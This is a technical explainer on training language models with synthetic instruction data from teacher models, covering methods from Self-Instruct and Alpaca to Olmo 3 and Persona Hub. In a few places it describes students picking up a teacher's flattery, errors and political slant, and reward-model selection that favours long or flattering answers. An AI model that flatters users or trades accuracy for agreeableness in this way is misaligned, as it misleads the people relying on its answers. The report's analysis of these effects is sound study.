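# Synthetic instruction data from stronger models and persona-conditioned fine-tuning

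## What it means to train one model on another model's answers

Synthetic instruction data is text that a language model writes for use in training a language model. It consists of instructions, such as questions, requests and small tasks, each paired with an answer to imitate. Developers usually use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers. In persona-conditioned fine-tuning, the model writing the data works from a description of either an imagined user who asks the questions or an assistant with a chosen tone or character, and developers then train on the result.

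The first assistants learned from answers that people wrote. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of an online textbook, Nathan Lambert dates the switch to model-written answers to the arrival of models as capable as GPT-4. According to Lambert, these models soon wrote better answers than most human writers could supply in bulk, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. The datasets have since grown. Stanford's 2023 Alpaca dataset has 52,000 prompts and roughly 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, has over a million prompts and roughly 10 billion tokens.

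### From continuing text to answering

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, appends it and repeats. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token, on a very large body of text, and it makes a poor assistant. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* notes that a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because a list of quiz questions is also likely text. *SELF-INSTRUCT* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) reports similar behavior in GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion adjustable weights. Given an instruction, it usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at a suitable point.

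Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the standard repair. Developers take an instruction dataset of N pairs and adjust the model's weights so that each answer becomes more probable after its instruction. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, write down the quantity that training drives down, the loss, in its usual form:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(answer | instruction)

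The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the instruction and the tokens before it. Suppose the dataset has a single pair, the question about France and the answer "Paris", followed by a marker that ends the answer. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 and the end marker 0.5, the answer has probability 0.1, and the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. If a training step raises "Paris" to 0.6 and leaves the marker unchanged, the answer has probability 0.3 and the loss falls to about 1.20. Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, other tokens must lose the 0.4 that "Paris" gained. One of them might be the "What" that would have begun another quiz question.

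The formula has no term for truth. Had the dataset given "Lyon" as the answer, the same arithmetic would have pushed up "Lyon".

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as the earlier training on raw text, but developers usually mask the instruction's tokens, as the RLHF Book explains, so the model is trained only to predict the answer. Wang and colleagues did the equivalent by setting the weight on the prompt to zero. The model therefore learns to give the kind of answers in the data when it is in the situations the instructions present.

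### Teacher and student

The model that writes the answers is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. People commonly call any such arrangement "distillation", which causes some confusion because the word has an older, narrower meaning, which is matching a teacher's full output distribution. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from a 2026 course on the same material, gives both this sense and the broader one of training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs.

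The narrower sense goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean pointed out that the probabilities a trained classifier gives to wrong answers are informative. It may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot, and the ratio reflects how the classifier generalises. So they trained the student on all of the teacher's probabilities instead of the single right label. They also raised the "temperature", a number that divides the teacher's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. This flattens the distribution and gives the small probabilities more influence on training.

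On images of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. In another experiment, researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected one bias term, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the large network assigned to images of other digits.

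For a language model, the same idea applies at every token. If q is the teacher's probability of a token and p is the student's, the loss at one position is −Σ q log p, summed over the whole vocabulary. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) splits this loss into the teacher's entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Training cannot change the teacher's entropy, so lowering the loss means reducing the divergence.

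Most developers cannot train a student to match the probabilities of somebody else's model, because they receive only its text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the teacher's distribution then becomes 1 on the token it wrote and 0 on every other token, so the sum in the formula reduces to −log p of the written token, which is the loss used in ordinary SFT. Suppose a teacher gives "Paris" a probability of 0.70 as the first word of its answer, "The" 0.29 (for "The capital of France is Paris") and "Lyon" 0.01. If the teacher writes "Paris", a student trained on its text receives only that word, without the three probabilities that a student matching the distribution would receive.

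With thousands of fresh samples for the same question, the counts would approximate the three numbers. But instruction datasets tend to hold one answer per instruction, and developers often pick it in a way that hides the alternatives. Xu and colleagues, for example, by default took the teacher's most probable token at each step, so "The" would never appear.

Training a model to imitate another model's text goes back to machine translation. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), Kim and Rush wanted a student model to match its teacher's distribution over whole sentences. This required an intractable sum over all possible sentences, so they replaced the sum with a single high-probability output from the teacher. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling from text alone, places the early open chat models Alpaca and Vicuna in the same tradition. Companies also use this method with their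 own models. Xu and colleagues note that Meta tuned its 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on answers from its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

A model can also learn from its own output, which is called self-training. If it trained on plain random samples of its own answers to the same prompts, the expected update to its weights would be zero, because the samples already follow its own probabilities. For self-training to work, the training text has to differ from what the model would have written anyway. One option is to filter the output. STaR, a method that van Duijn and colleagues describe, has a model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers and keeps only the attempts that reach the correct answer. Another option is to give the model a richer prompt when it generates the training text. In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 wrote tasks and answers with human-written examples in its prompt,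 then trained on them without those examples.

Even experts sometimes confuse these arrangements. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues presents Self-Instruct as a demonstration that smaller open models can learn from a stronger proprietary one. In the original experiment, GPT-3 was both teacher and student, though others later used the recipe to train smaller models on a stronger one's answers. A gain from text imitation might come from the stronger model's knowledge, but a gain from self-training cannot, because no stronger model took part.

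In on-policy distillation, a newer family of methods, the student produces an answer and the teacher gives feedback on it. This is meant to address a weakness of SFT on fixed text from any source. The student practises only on continuing text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Lambert notes in his lecture that token-by-token matching normally requires both models to split text into the same tokens, which is part of why the method works best within one company's model family. Most of the datasets covered in this report consist of fixed text from a teacher.

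### What reaches a student through text alone

The student's training data contain the teacher's wording, its usual length and layout, its refusals, its written reasoning and its mistakes. According to *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student does not have access to the teacher's token probabilities, its hidden states (the internal numbers it computes to produce each token) or its weights. As a result, a fact to which the teacher assigned a probability near 100% and a guess to which it assigned 40% can look identical in the training data, unless the teacher expressed its doubt in words.

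Model providers and dataset developers can also leave things out of the training data. Providers of closed reasoning models have stopped returning the full reasoning before an answer, as Lambert notes in the lecture, so a student trained on their output gets conclusions with much of the working removed. Developers may also instruct the teacher to behave a certain way, such as cheerfully, and then leave the instruction out of the training text, so the student is trained only on the cheerful answers. Prompt distillation omits the instruction deliberately, as a training technique.

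### System prompts, judges and LoRA

Guidance of that sort usually goes in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before a conversation. Chat models receive their input divided into system, user and assistant roles. The RLHF Book gives the example of an instruction to be a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate. A system prompt changes the model's replies while it is present but does not change the weights.

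An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares texts in place of a human rater. In the benchmarks that Xu and colleagues used, a GPT model compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and a student's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Judges are cheap and fast, but Lambert cites work showing that they rate inconsistently and rate their own writing above other models'. Xu and colleagues also suspected that the judge in their experiments had given some students lower scores because their answers were short. Careful experimenters therefore check the judge's ratings against human ratings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) used GPT-4o as the judge and collected human labels for 470 of the answers.

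LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the model's original weights and training a small add-on. A 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, for example, has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by r and r by 4,096, where r is the rank. At rank 8, that leaves 65,536 numbers to train, 0.4% of the original count. Ibrahim and colleagues used rank 8 for their four open models. For GPT-4o, they used OpenAI's service, which adjusts all the weights. Its tone shifted at a comparable pace, so the small add-on was evidently large enough to change a model's tone.

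### Where a persona comes in

A plain answer to the instruction "Can I freeze cooked rice?" might be "Yes. Cool it within an hour, freeze it in a sealed container, and use it within a month." In a warm voice, the same answer becomes "You absolutely can, and what a sensible habit! Let it cool within the hour, tuck it into a sealed container, and we'll make sure it gets eaten within a month." The advice is the same, but the warm version adds a compliment, which is a small judgement about the user. The compliment is harmless here, but it would be less so if the user had just described leaving the rice out overnight.

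Ibrahim and colleagues built their training data by having GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations in the style of a close and supportive friend. They told it to keep every fact and change only the style. They also told it to reassure the user and validate the user's feelings, which is a borderline case between style and content.

That persona describes the assistant, but a persona can also describe the user. A developer can ask the teacher to write questions as a night-shift nurse, a retired surveyor or a ten-year-old would, and then to answer them in its ordinary voice. The nurse might ask whether rice cooked at six in the evening is safe to eat at three in the morning. PersonaHub is a large collection of such descriptions, created to make generated data more varied in this way.

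Because the loss ignores instructions, a user's persona affects the student indirectly, by changing the situations in which the student practises and the teacher's replies. An assistant's persona has a direct effect because it is expressed in the replies the student is trained to reproduce. In *Crafting Model Character and Products*, Lambert describes deliberately training in such a persona as character training, which changes the weights so that a model has a stable manner by default, whereas a prompt changes its manner for one conversation. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, the main trade-offs of character training are not publicly known.

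Studies of this kind of training first need to establish whether the student gains ability or only copies the teacher's style. A student that writes in its teacher's confident, orderly style may look more capable than it is, and both Song and Zheng, and van Duijn and colleagues, warn that students can copy the style while their knowledge lags behind. The training data may also lack variety. A teacher can produce a million instructions overnight, but if most are the same few requests reworded, the student trains on only a few distinct tasks. The student may also pick up traits the developer didn't want, because the loss rewards it for reproducing every token of an answer alike, including the teacher's compliments and mistakes as well as its facts.

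## How a language model writes an instruction dataset

Writing an instruction dataset by hand means thinking up and answering thousands of different tasks. Self-Instruct, a 2022 method that trained GPT-3 on its own text, needed only 175 human-written examples. A model writes tasks, a model answers them, and a program removes the bad ones. Most later methods keep this outline and change one part of it.

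### Self-Instruct, step by step

Wang and colleagues, together with their labmates, wrote a starting pool of 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. If the instruction is to sort a list, for instance, the example gives a list as the input and the sorted list as the output.

To generate new instructions, the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt that began with "Come up with a series of tasks", listed eight instructions from the pool as tasks 1 to 8, and ended with "Task 9:". Humans had written six of the eight. GPT-3 had written the other two in earlier rounds, and the researchers included them for variety. The prompt was a numbered list, which even a base model can continue. GPT-3 could add up to seven tasks before the software cut it off.

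GPT-3 then labelled each new instruction as a classification task or not. A classification task has a small, fixed set of possible answers, such as deciding whether an email is a promotion. The prompt for this step contained 12 examples of classification tasks and 19 of other tasks.

Whether a task was labelled as classification determined how GPT-3 wrote its examples. For most tasks it worked input-first, making up an input if the task needed one and then writing the output. This worked poorly for classification. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually made up a grammatical sentence, so the answer was nearly always the same. A student model can do well on such data by learning to give the common answer regardless of the sentence. For classification tasks, Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 work output-first, listing the possible labels and then writing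 an input to fit each one. The grammar task then included ungrammatical sentences too.

The last step was filtering. A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts:

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in first text + words in second text)

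For example, "Write a poem about the sea" has six words, and "Write a short poem about the sea" has seven. All six words of the first appear in order in the second, so the score is 12/13, or about 0.92, and the filter rejects whichever instruction comes later.

The score depends only on wording, so the filter accepts some near-duplicate tasks and rejects some distinct ones. "Compose verses on the ocean" passes because it shares only one word with the first poem instruction and scores 0.18, although the task is practically the same. "Translate this sentence into French" and "Translate this sentence into Swahili" score 0.8, so the pool can hold only one of them, even though a model that can do the first may not be able to do the second.

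Other rules removed instructions that mentioned images, pictures or graphs, which GPT-3 could not process, and instructions that were too long or too short. The software also dropped exact duplicate examples, examples whose output repeated the input, and examples that had the same input but different outputs. None of these rules tests whether an answer is right, and one of the researchers who checked 200 examples by hand found some fault in nearly half of them.

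### What GPT-3 gained from its own text

The process yielded 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances, which are single worked examples of a task. About a fifth of the instructions were classification tasks. The average output was 19 words long. Generating the dataset cost around $600 in API fees, and fine-tuning GPT-3 on it cost another $338.

Wang and colleagues tested the trained model on Super-NaturalInstructions, a benchmark of language-processing tasks. They used 100 examples from each of 119 tasks that the model had not trained on, and scored answers by their ROUGE-L overlap with a reference answer. GPT-3 scored 6.8 before the training and 39.9 after. InstructGPT-001, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 using human-written demonstrations and private user data, scored 40.8.

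These models are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful. GPT-3 was fine-tuned on instruction data it generated itself, so none of the 33-point gain came from a stronger model.

Much of this gain may not be new ability. T5-LM, an untuned base model with 11 billion weights compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, scored 25.7 on the same test. GPT-3 was surely more capable than T5-LM, so its score of 6.8 probably reflects its tendency to keep generating text after the answer, which lowers ROUGE-L scores. The human ratings are harder to explain this way. On 252 new instructions for more practical tasks, such as writing emails, the tuned GPT-3 came within 5 percentage points of InstructGPT-001 when answers with minor flaws counted as acceptable.

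As the training data grew, gains on the practical instructions almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions, but better answers still helped. When Wang and colleagues kept their instructions and inputs and trained GPT-3 on new outputs from the stronger InstructGPT-003, the resulting model did 10% better in the human ratings. This was no longer self-training, because a different model wrote the outputs.

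### Alpaca brings in a stronger teacher

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built a whole dataset this way. They used the same 175 seed tasks and a simplified version of the pipeline, but had InstructGPT-003 (text-davinci-003 in the API) write both the instructions and the answers. The student was LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 4% as many weights as GPT-3. Generating the 52,000 instructions and answers cost less than $500, and training took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

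Five of the researchers then compared Alpaca's answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, its true win rate could plausibly be from about 43% to 58%. Wang and colleagues had written the questions to test Self-Instruct, so they also resembled the kinds of requests in the training data.

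Despite the near-tie, Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than its teacher, text-davinci-003. They showed an example in which it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974. Alpaca's answers were also shorter than ChatGPT's because it learned from text-davinci-003's short answers, though nobody had chosen that length deliberately.

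In practice, anyone with API access and $600 could now make a passable assistant, but OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to develop competing models. Partly for this reason, the Stanford group limited Alpaca to academic research.

### Making the tasks harder

Self-Instruct gives a developer little control over difficulty, and most of Alpaca's instructions are easy. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which has a model rewrite existing instructions into harder ones, one step at a time.

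At each step the software picks one of six rewriting prompts at random. Five of them make the instruction more demanding: they add a constraint, deepen the question, replace general terms with specific ones, require more steps of reasoning, or attach complicated input such as a table or code. The sixth produces a new and rarer instruction in the same field, to widen coverage. The model may add only 10 to 20 words at a time because, according to *WizardLM*, a dataset of only extremely complex tasks would harm the student's performance on other tasks.

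For example, "Can I freeze cooked rice?" might become "Can I freeze cooked rice that has been in the fridge for two days, if I have no airtight container?" The sixth prompt might instead turn it into a question about keeping cooked quinoa on a week-long hike.

ChatGPT rewrote the instructions and answered them. A rewrite failed if ChatGPT judged that it added nothing to the old instruction, or if it copied phrases from the rewriting prompt. It also failed if the answer consisted only of punctuation and filler words, or if the answer contained "sorry" and ran to fewer than 80 words. After a failure, the old instruction went back into the pool for another try. Four rounds turned Alpaca's 52,000 instructions into about 250,000.

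The rule about "sorry" is an easy way to spot tasks that were too hard for the teacher, but it also removes short, polite refusals that a developer might want the student to learn. It doesn't catch tasks that the teacher answered confidently but incorrectly.

The developers trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of the new examples and compared it with Vicuna, which was trained on 70,000 real user conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote the answers in both datasets, so the main difference was the questions. Human raters preferred the model trained on evolved instructions by 12.4 percentage points on a new test of 218 instructions, but by only 3.8 points on Vicuna's own 80 questions. The developers had built the larger test to include more hard tasks, which suited their method. The model lost to ChatGPT overall, winning 28.0% of comparisons to ChatGPT's 40.8%. It beat ChatGPT on the hardest tasks, 42.9%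 to 35.0%, though a test of 218 instructions cannot contain many of those.

### Finding the question for an existing answer

The web contains a great deal of text that would make good answers but has no matching questions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, trained a model to write the missing questions.

"Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation" starts with 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers. It trains LLaMA on these pairs in reverse, to predict the instruction from the answer. This "backward" model then takes 502,133 passages from web pages and writes an instruction that each passage might answer. For example, a passage on pruning roses could get the instruction "Explain how to prune a rose bush."

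Many of the pairs were poor because the passage was badly written or the instruction did not fit it. So Li and colleagues trained a second copy of LLaMA on the 3,200 pairs in the normal direction and had it rate every new pair on a five-point scale. They trained a better model on the best pairs, used it to rate the new pairs again, and kept 41,821, about 8% of the total.

The model got steadily better at following instructions as the researchers added selected pairs, but adding unselected pairs did not improve it. A version with 65 billion weights beat text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, while a model of the same size trained on 1,000 carefully chosen human examples won 62.7%.

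LLaMA, like GPT-3 in Self-Instruct, had no stronger teacher here. But people wrote the answers, so it did not pick up another model's phrasing. It could instead pick up the style of web pages, and Li and colleagues guarded against this by adding a sentence to each training example. The sentence on seed examples instructed the model to answer in the style of an AI assistant, and the one on web examples was about answering with knowledge from web search.

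*HSS-Synth* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) revived the method for the humanities and social sciences, where questions often have no correct answer to check against. Qwen3-30B-A3B writes an instruction for a cleaned-up web document, along with a persona for the user. To check the instruction, the model answers it without seeing the document. If that answer differs too much from the document in its main content, the method drops the pair. Finally, the model writes a fresh answer with the document in view, and the student trains on that answer instead of the document.

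In tests by Peng and colleagues, a student trained on the rewritten instructions without the check averaged 51.3 over 16 benchmarks. The check raised this to 55.2, and showing the model the document while it answered raised it to 57.8. Peng and colleagues also concluded that the web documents themselves make unsuitable answers, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues' earlier result. The difference may be partly because Li and colleagues discarded 92% of their pairs. Also, a 2025 model given a good source writes far better answers than LLaMA could in 2023.

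### Letting the model write the user's turn

All the methods so far need starting material, either seed tasks or documents. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does without it by using an aligned model, which here means one its developer has already trained to act as an assistant.

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, in which special markers show where the user's turn begins and ends. Xu and colleagues sent Llama 3 Instruct only the opening marker, and the model continued the text with a plausible user message. The researchers then put this message into a new conversation and let the model answer it as usual. Because the software samples tokens at random, repeating the process gives a different message each time.

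It is a little surprising that this works, because developers usually mask the instruction during fine-tuning, so the model isn't directly trained to write users' messages. Xu and colleagues suggest that models retain some memory of the instructions in their training data, but leave the question open.

The 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 generated 4 million pairs of instructions and answers. The smaller model produced 3 million of them, taking about an hour and a half on a four-processor server to write the instructions and 50 hours to write the answers. Over half of the tasks in the larger model's data were requests for information. A system prompt can change the mix of tasks, for instance by describing the model as a maths tutor or as an assistant for Chinese speakers.

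To remove repeats, Xu and colleagues converted each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance from each embedding to its nearest neighbour. This can catch the pair that ROUGE-L misses, since the embeddings of "Compose verses on the ocean" and "Write a poem about the sea" should be close together.

Magpie then trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on the data it had generated. On AlpacaEval 2, a test scored by an LLM judge, the resulting model beat Meta's Instruct version, which Meta had trained on over 10 million examples and then on preferences. Meta had released the weights of its assistant but kept the training data private, and Magpie produced a usable substitute for that data from the weights alone.

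Peng and colleagues later compared many of these datasets on one newer base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, using up to 230,000 pairs from each. Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 50.7 over 16 benchmarks. Evol-Instruct data raised the average to 51.0, Magpie data to 54.6 and their own data to 57.8, while the official assistant version scored 60.7. These differences don't reflect the methods alone, because the answers in the Evol-Instruct data came from ChatGPT in 2023 and those in the newest dataset came from a much more recent model. The results suggest that an old dataset adds little to a modern base model, however good the method behind it.

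### Choosing among several answers

Developers can also have the teacher answer each question several times and keep the best answer. If a teacher gets a problem right 30% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − 0.7^k, which is 94% for eight attempts. The student can therefore train on answers that are better than the teacher's average, provided developers can identify the good ones.

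For open-ended requests, developers usually score answers with a reward model, which is trained to predict how much people would like an answer. In the Magpie paper, Xu and colleagues sampled several answers to each selected instruction and scored them all with a reward model. They paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers for preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. For supervised fine-tuning, a developer would keep only the top answer.

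This kind of selection is only as good as the scorer. If the reward model gives higher scores to long or flattering answers, the selected data will be longer and more flattering than the teacher's usual output. Drawing more samples makes this worse because there are more extreme answers to choose from.

When a task has a checkable result, developers can avoid the problem by using a program to check it. They can run code against tests or, as in STaR, compare a model's final answer on a maths problem with the known solution. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), which covers training models to work at the command line, describes experiments that kept only the teacher's attempts that passed the tests.

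### A recent recipe: Olmo 3

Current pipelines combine several of these methods. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati et al., 2026) describes software that treats a dataset as a table whose columns depend on one another. One column might draw a topic and a difficulty level from proportions set by the developer, the next might hold a question that a model writes to match, and later ones might hold the answer, the result of an automatic check and an LLM judge's score. The developer inspects a small sample and revises the design before generating the rest. This lets the developer plan some of the variety in advance, whereas Self-Instruct relied on deleting repeats afterwards. NVIDIA has used the software to make data for its Nemotron models.

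For a complete recipe with numbers, *Olmo 3* (2025) is a good source, because the Allen Institute for AI releases its training data along with its models. Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The supervised fine-tuning data for the 7-billion-weight Think model contain 2,268,468 examples. These are the main parts:

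| Part | Examples | Source of the questions | Teacher | Check on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 752,997 | OpenThoughts 3 | QwQ-32B | Solution must be complete |
| Python algorithms | 466,677 | Four public collections | QwQ-32B | Tests written by GPT-4.1 |
| Instructions with exact constraints | 358,915 | Earlier Olmo-related data, and new questions written with user personas | QwQ-32B | A program checks each constraint |
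| General chat | 89,854 | Conversations from WildChat and OpenAssistant | DeepSeek R1 | General filters only |
| Safety | 89,642 | Three existing datasets | DeepSeek R1 | General filters only |

QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 are Chinese models that output their reasoning. The Olmo developers needed this because they wanted the student model to imitate the reasoning as well as the answer. The remaining examples cover science, other languages, tables, and more code and maths.

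The totals overstate the number of different tasks. The maths part repeats each problem up to 16 times with different solutions, so its 750,000 examples cover roughly 50,000 problems. For the Python part, QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 programs per problem, and the developers kept those that passed the tests. This repetition has a benefit, since the student model trains on several ways to solve the same problem.

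The filters for Olmo 3 go well beyond those of Self-Instruct. The developers removed examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning or heavy repetition. They also removed answers that mentioned other AI companies, since a student trained on them might identify itself as another company's product. In addition, they removed reasoning that contained many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. NVIDIA had a similar problem with some of its teacher models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a search for phrases such as "our nation" and "our values", after an audit found text promoting nationalistic narratives. Such a search would miss a political slant expressed in other words.

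The Olmo developers also removed requests unrelated to the model's purpose, such as drawing a picture, and thinned out the many plain greetings in the chat data. They then searched for overlap with the benchmarks they would later use, because a student model trained on the test questions gets an inflated score. They split each test question into overlapping runs of eight tokens and deleted any training example that contained at least half of these runs. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* describes a rule that deletes any prompt sharing a single run of 14 tokens with a test question.

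To choose the mixture, the developers trained one model on 100,000 reasoning examples and others on those examples plus up to 100,000 of one other kind. Each added kind raised the score on at least one benchmark but often lowered scores on others. General chat data, for example, raised the score on a chat benchmark from 19.0 to 38.5 but lowered it on one coding benchmark from 35.4 to 28.7. The final mixture includes some of every kind they tested.

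The Instruct model has its own dataset of 2,152,112 examples. The developers reused many of the same questions, removed any reasoning, and replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. They also added about 228,000 examples of a model using tools such as a search engine. In most of these examples, no tool ran, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 wrote the entire exchange, including the user's request, the assistant's replies and the tool results.

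## How personas are written into questions and answers

Olmo 3's instructions with exact constraints include questions that a model wrote from descriptions of imagined users. Developers can bring a description like this into the data at several points. Write T for the teacher, x for a question, y for an answer, u for a user's persona and a for an assistant's persona. The symbol ~ means "sampled from", and the teacher sees whatever stands to the right of the bar:

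- Generating a question: x ~ T(· | u)
- Rewriting a question: x′ ~ T(· | x, u)
- Rewriting an answer: y′ ~ T(· | x, y, a)
- Regenerating an answer: y′ ~ T(· | x, a)

A teacher model that rewrites an answer is given the original, so it has to change only the style. If the original says to use frozen rice within a month, a warm rewrite should keep that limit, even if the teacher's own answer would have been three months. A teacher that regenerates the answer writes it from scratch, so the persona can also affect the content. For example, a cautious persona might lead it to advise throwing the rice away.

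Rewriting therefore suits experiments on tone, because each new answer has nearly the same content as the old one. Ibrahim and colleagues made their warm training data this way. Regeneration suits developers who also want to replace weak answers, but if the student then behaves differently, the cause could be the new tone or the new content.

### Storing the persona or removing it

The developer must also decide whether to keep the persona in the training example. If an assistant persona is kept, it normally becomes a system prompt. The example is then (a, x, y′), and training raises p(y′ | a, x), the probability of the answer when the description is present, so the student learns to take on a character on request. If the developer deletes the persona, the example is (x, y′) and training raises p(y′ | x), so the student learns to give the same answer without the description.

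With enough examples, a student that minimises this second loss reproduces the average of what the teacher did for each question:

p(y | x) = Σ P(a | x) T(y | x, a)

The sum runs over the personas, and P(a | x) is the share of examples with question x that used persona a. If the whole dataset used one cheerful persona, that share would be 1 and the student would be cheerful by default. If the developer assigned a cheerful and a terse persona at random, the student would be cheerful about half the time. If the developer used the terse persona only for users who typed tersely, the student could learn to choose its manner based on the question.

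### Prompt distillation

Prompt distillation means generating answers with a prompt and then training a model on those answers without the prompt. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it as "context distillation" in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They had found that a base model would act as an assistant if its input began with 14 fictional conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. But the conversations totaled 4,600 words and took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens the model could read at once.

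Fine-tuning a model on the 14 conversations has a different effect from putting them in its prompt. Askell and colleagues give the example of a prompt that counts from 1 to 63. Given this prompt, a model predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list instead learns that such lists are common, which gives it no reason to predict 64 at the start of a new text.

They instead trained the model to match, without the prompt, the probabilities it had given with the prompt. For a prompt t and an input x, *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) gives the loss as

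L = E_x [ KL( p(y | t, x) ‖ p_new(y | x) ) ]

Here E_x is an average over inputs and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The prompt appears only in the first term, which comes from the original model and stays fixed. Suppose a prompt asking for warmth raises the chance that a reply opens with "You" from 0.1 to 0.8. If we group all other openings together, the divergence at that token starts at 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. It reaches zero only when the new model gives "You" a probability of 0.8 with no prompt, which makes the warm opening its default.

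Human raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence that distillation made the model worse. In the larger models, prompting and distillation reduced toxic text by similar amounts.

A developer can remove the model's written reasoning from the training examples as well as the instructions. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) gave a model instructions and had it write out its reasoning before its final answer, then trained the same model to give that answer from the task alone. The method worked even for adding eight-digit numbers.

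According to *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), context distillation uses the same model as teacher and student, whereas developers of persona data often use two different models. When developers remove the prompt from the training data, users can't switch the behaviour off by deleting a prompt, and anyone who inspects the dataset sees the answers without the instruction that shaped them.

### Persona Hub

Self-Instruct got varied tasks from one model by changing the examples in the prompt. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) instead put a different persona in each prompt.

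Ge and colleagues built Persona Hub at the Chinese company Tencent in two steps. In text-to-persona, a model reads a web page and describes someone likely to read, write, like or dislike it. A guideline on giving injections to children, for instance, leads to a paediatric nurse. Some people rarely appear in web text, so in the second step, persona-to-persona, the model describes people who have a close relationship with an existing persona. The nurse leads to a chronically ill child, a colleague and a medical supplier. They ran six rounds of this expansion.

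They removed near-duplicates twice, first by comparing the words in the descriptions and then their embeddings, with a similarity limit of 0.9 each time. This left 1,015,863,523 personas, most one or two sentences long.

GPT-4 was asked to create a challenging maths problem with a given persona. It wrote a question about whether a truck could make three deliveries on one tank for the persona of a removal company's driver, and one about the rate of a reaction for a chemist. The driver's problem is simple arithmetic in a new setting, so a new persona doesn't guarantee new mathematics. Problems written with personas of professional mathematicians tended to be harder.

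Ge and colleagues generated 1.09 million problems this way, had GPT-4o solve them, and trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 on 1.07 million of them. The trained model scored 64.9% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, which was high for a small model in 2024 and about the same as an early version of GPT-4 Turbo. The developer's assistant version of Qwen2-7B scored 49.6%, possibly under a different scoring method.

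This result is weaker evidence for the personas themselves. Ge and colleagues didn't report a matching run on a million problems written without personas, so the gain could come mostly from the number of problems and from GPT-4o's solutions. Two maths experts checked 200 of the problems and found only seven invalid, but they didn't check the solutions used for training.

Ge and colleagues also compared problems written for similar personas. When two personas had a similarity of 0.9, their problems usually had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.75. They concluded that the personas could keep data diverse even at a billion examples. But we can't tell from similarity within chosen pairs how many problems in such a large set would nearly copy another. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) cites independent work in which persona prompts alone produced only limited diversity.

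### Representative users and rare users

Persona Hub reflects the people who appear on the web and those connected to them, rather than the population of a country. NVIDIA instead built persona banks for individual countries. The first, *Nemotron-Personas* (2025), drew on US census data and academic research into names and personality traits. By October 2025 the US bank had 6 million personas, according to *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025).

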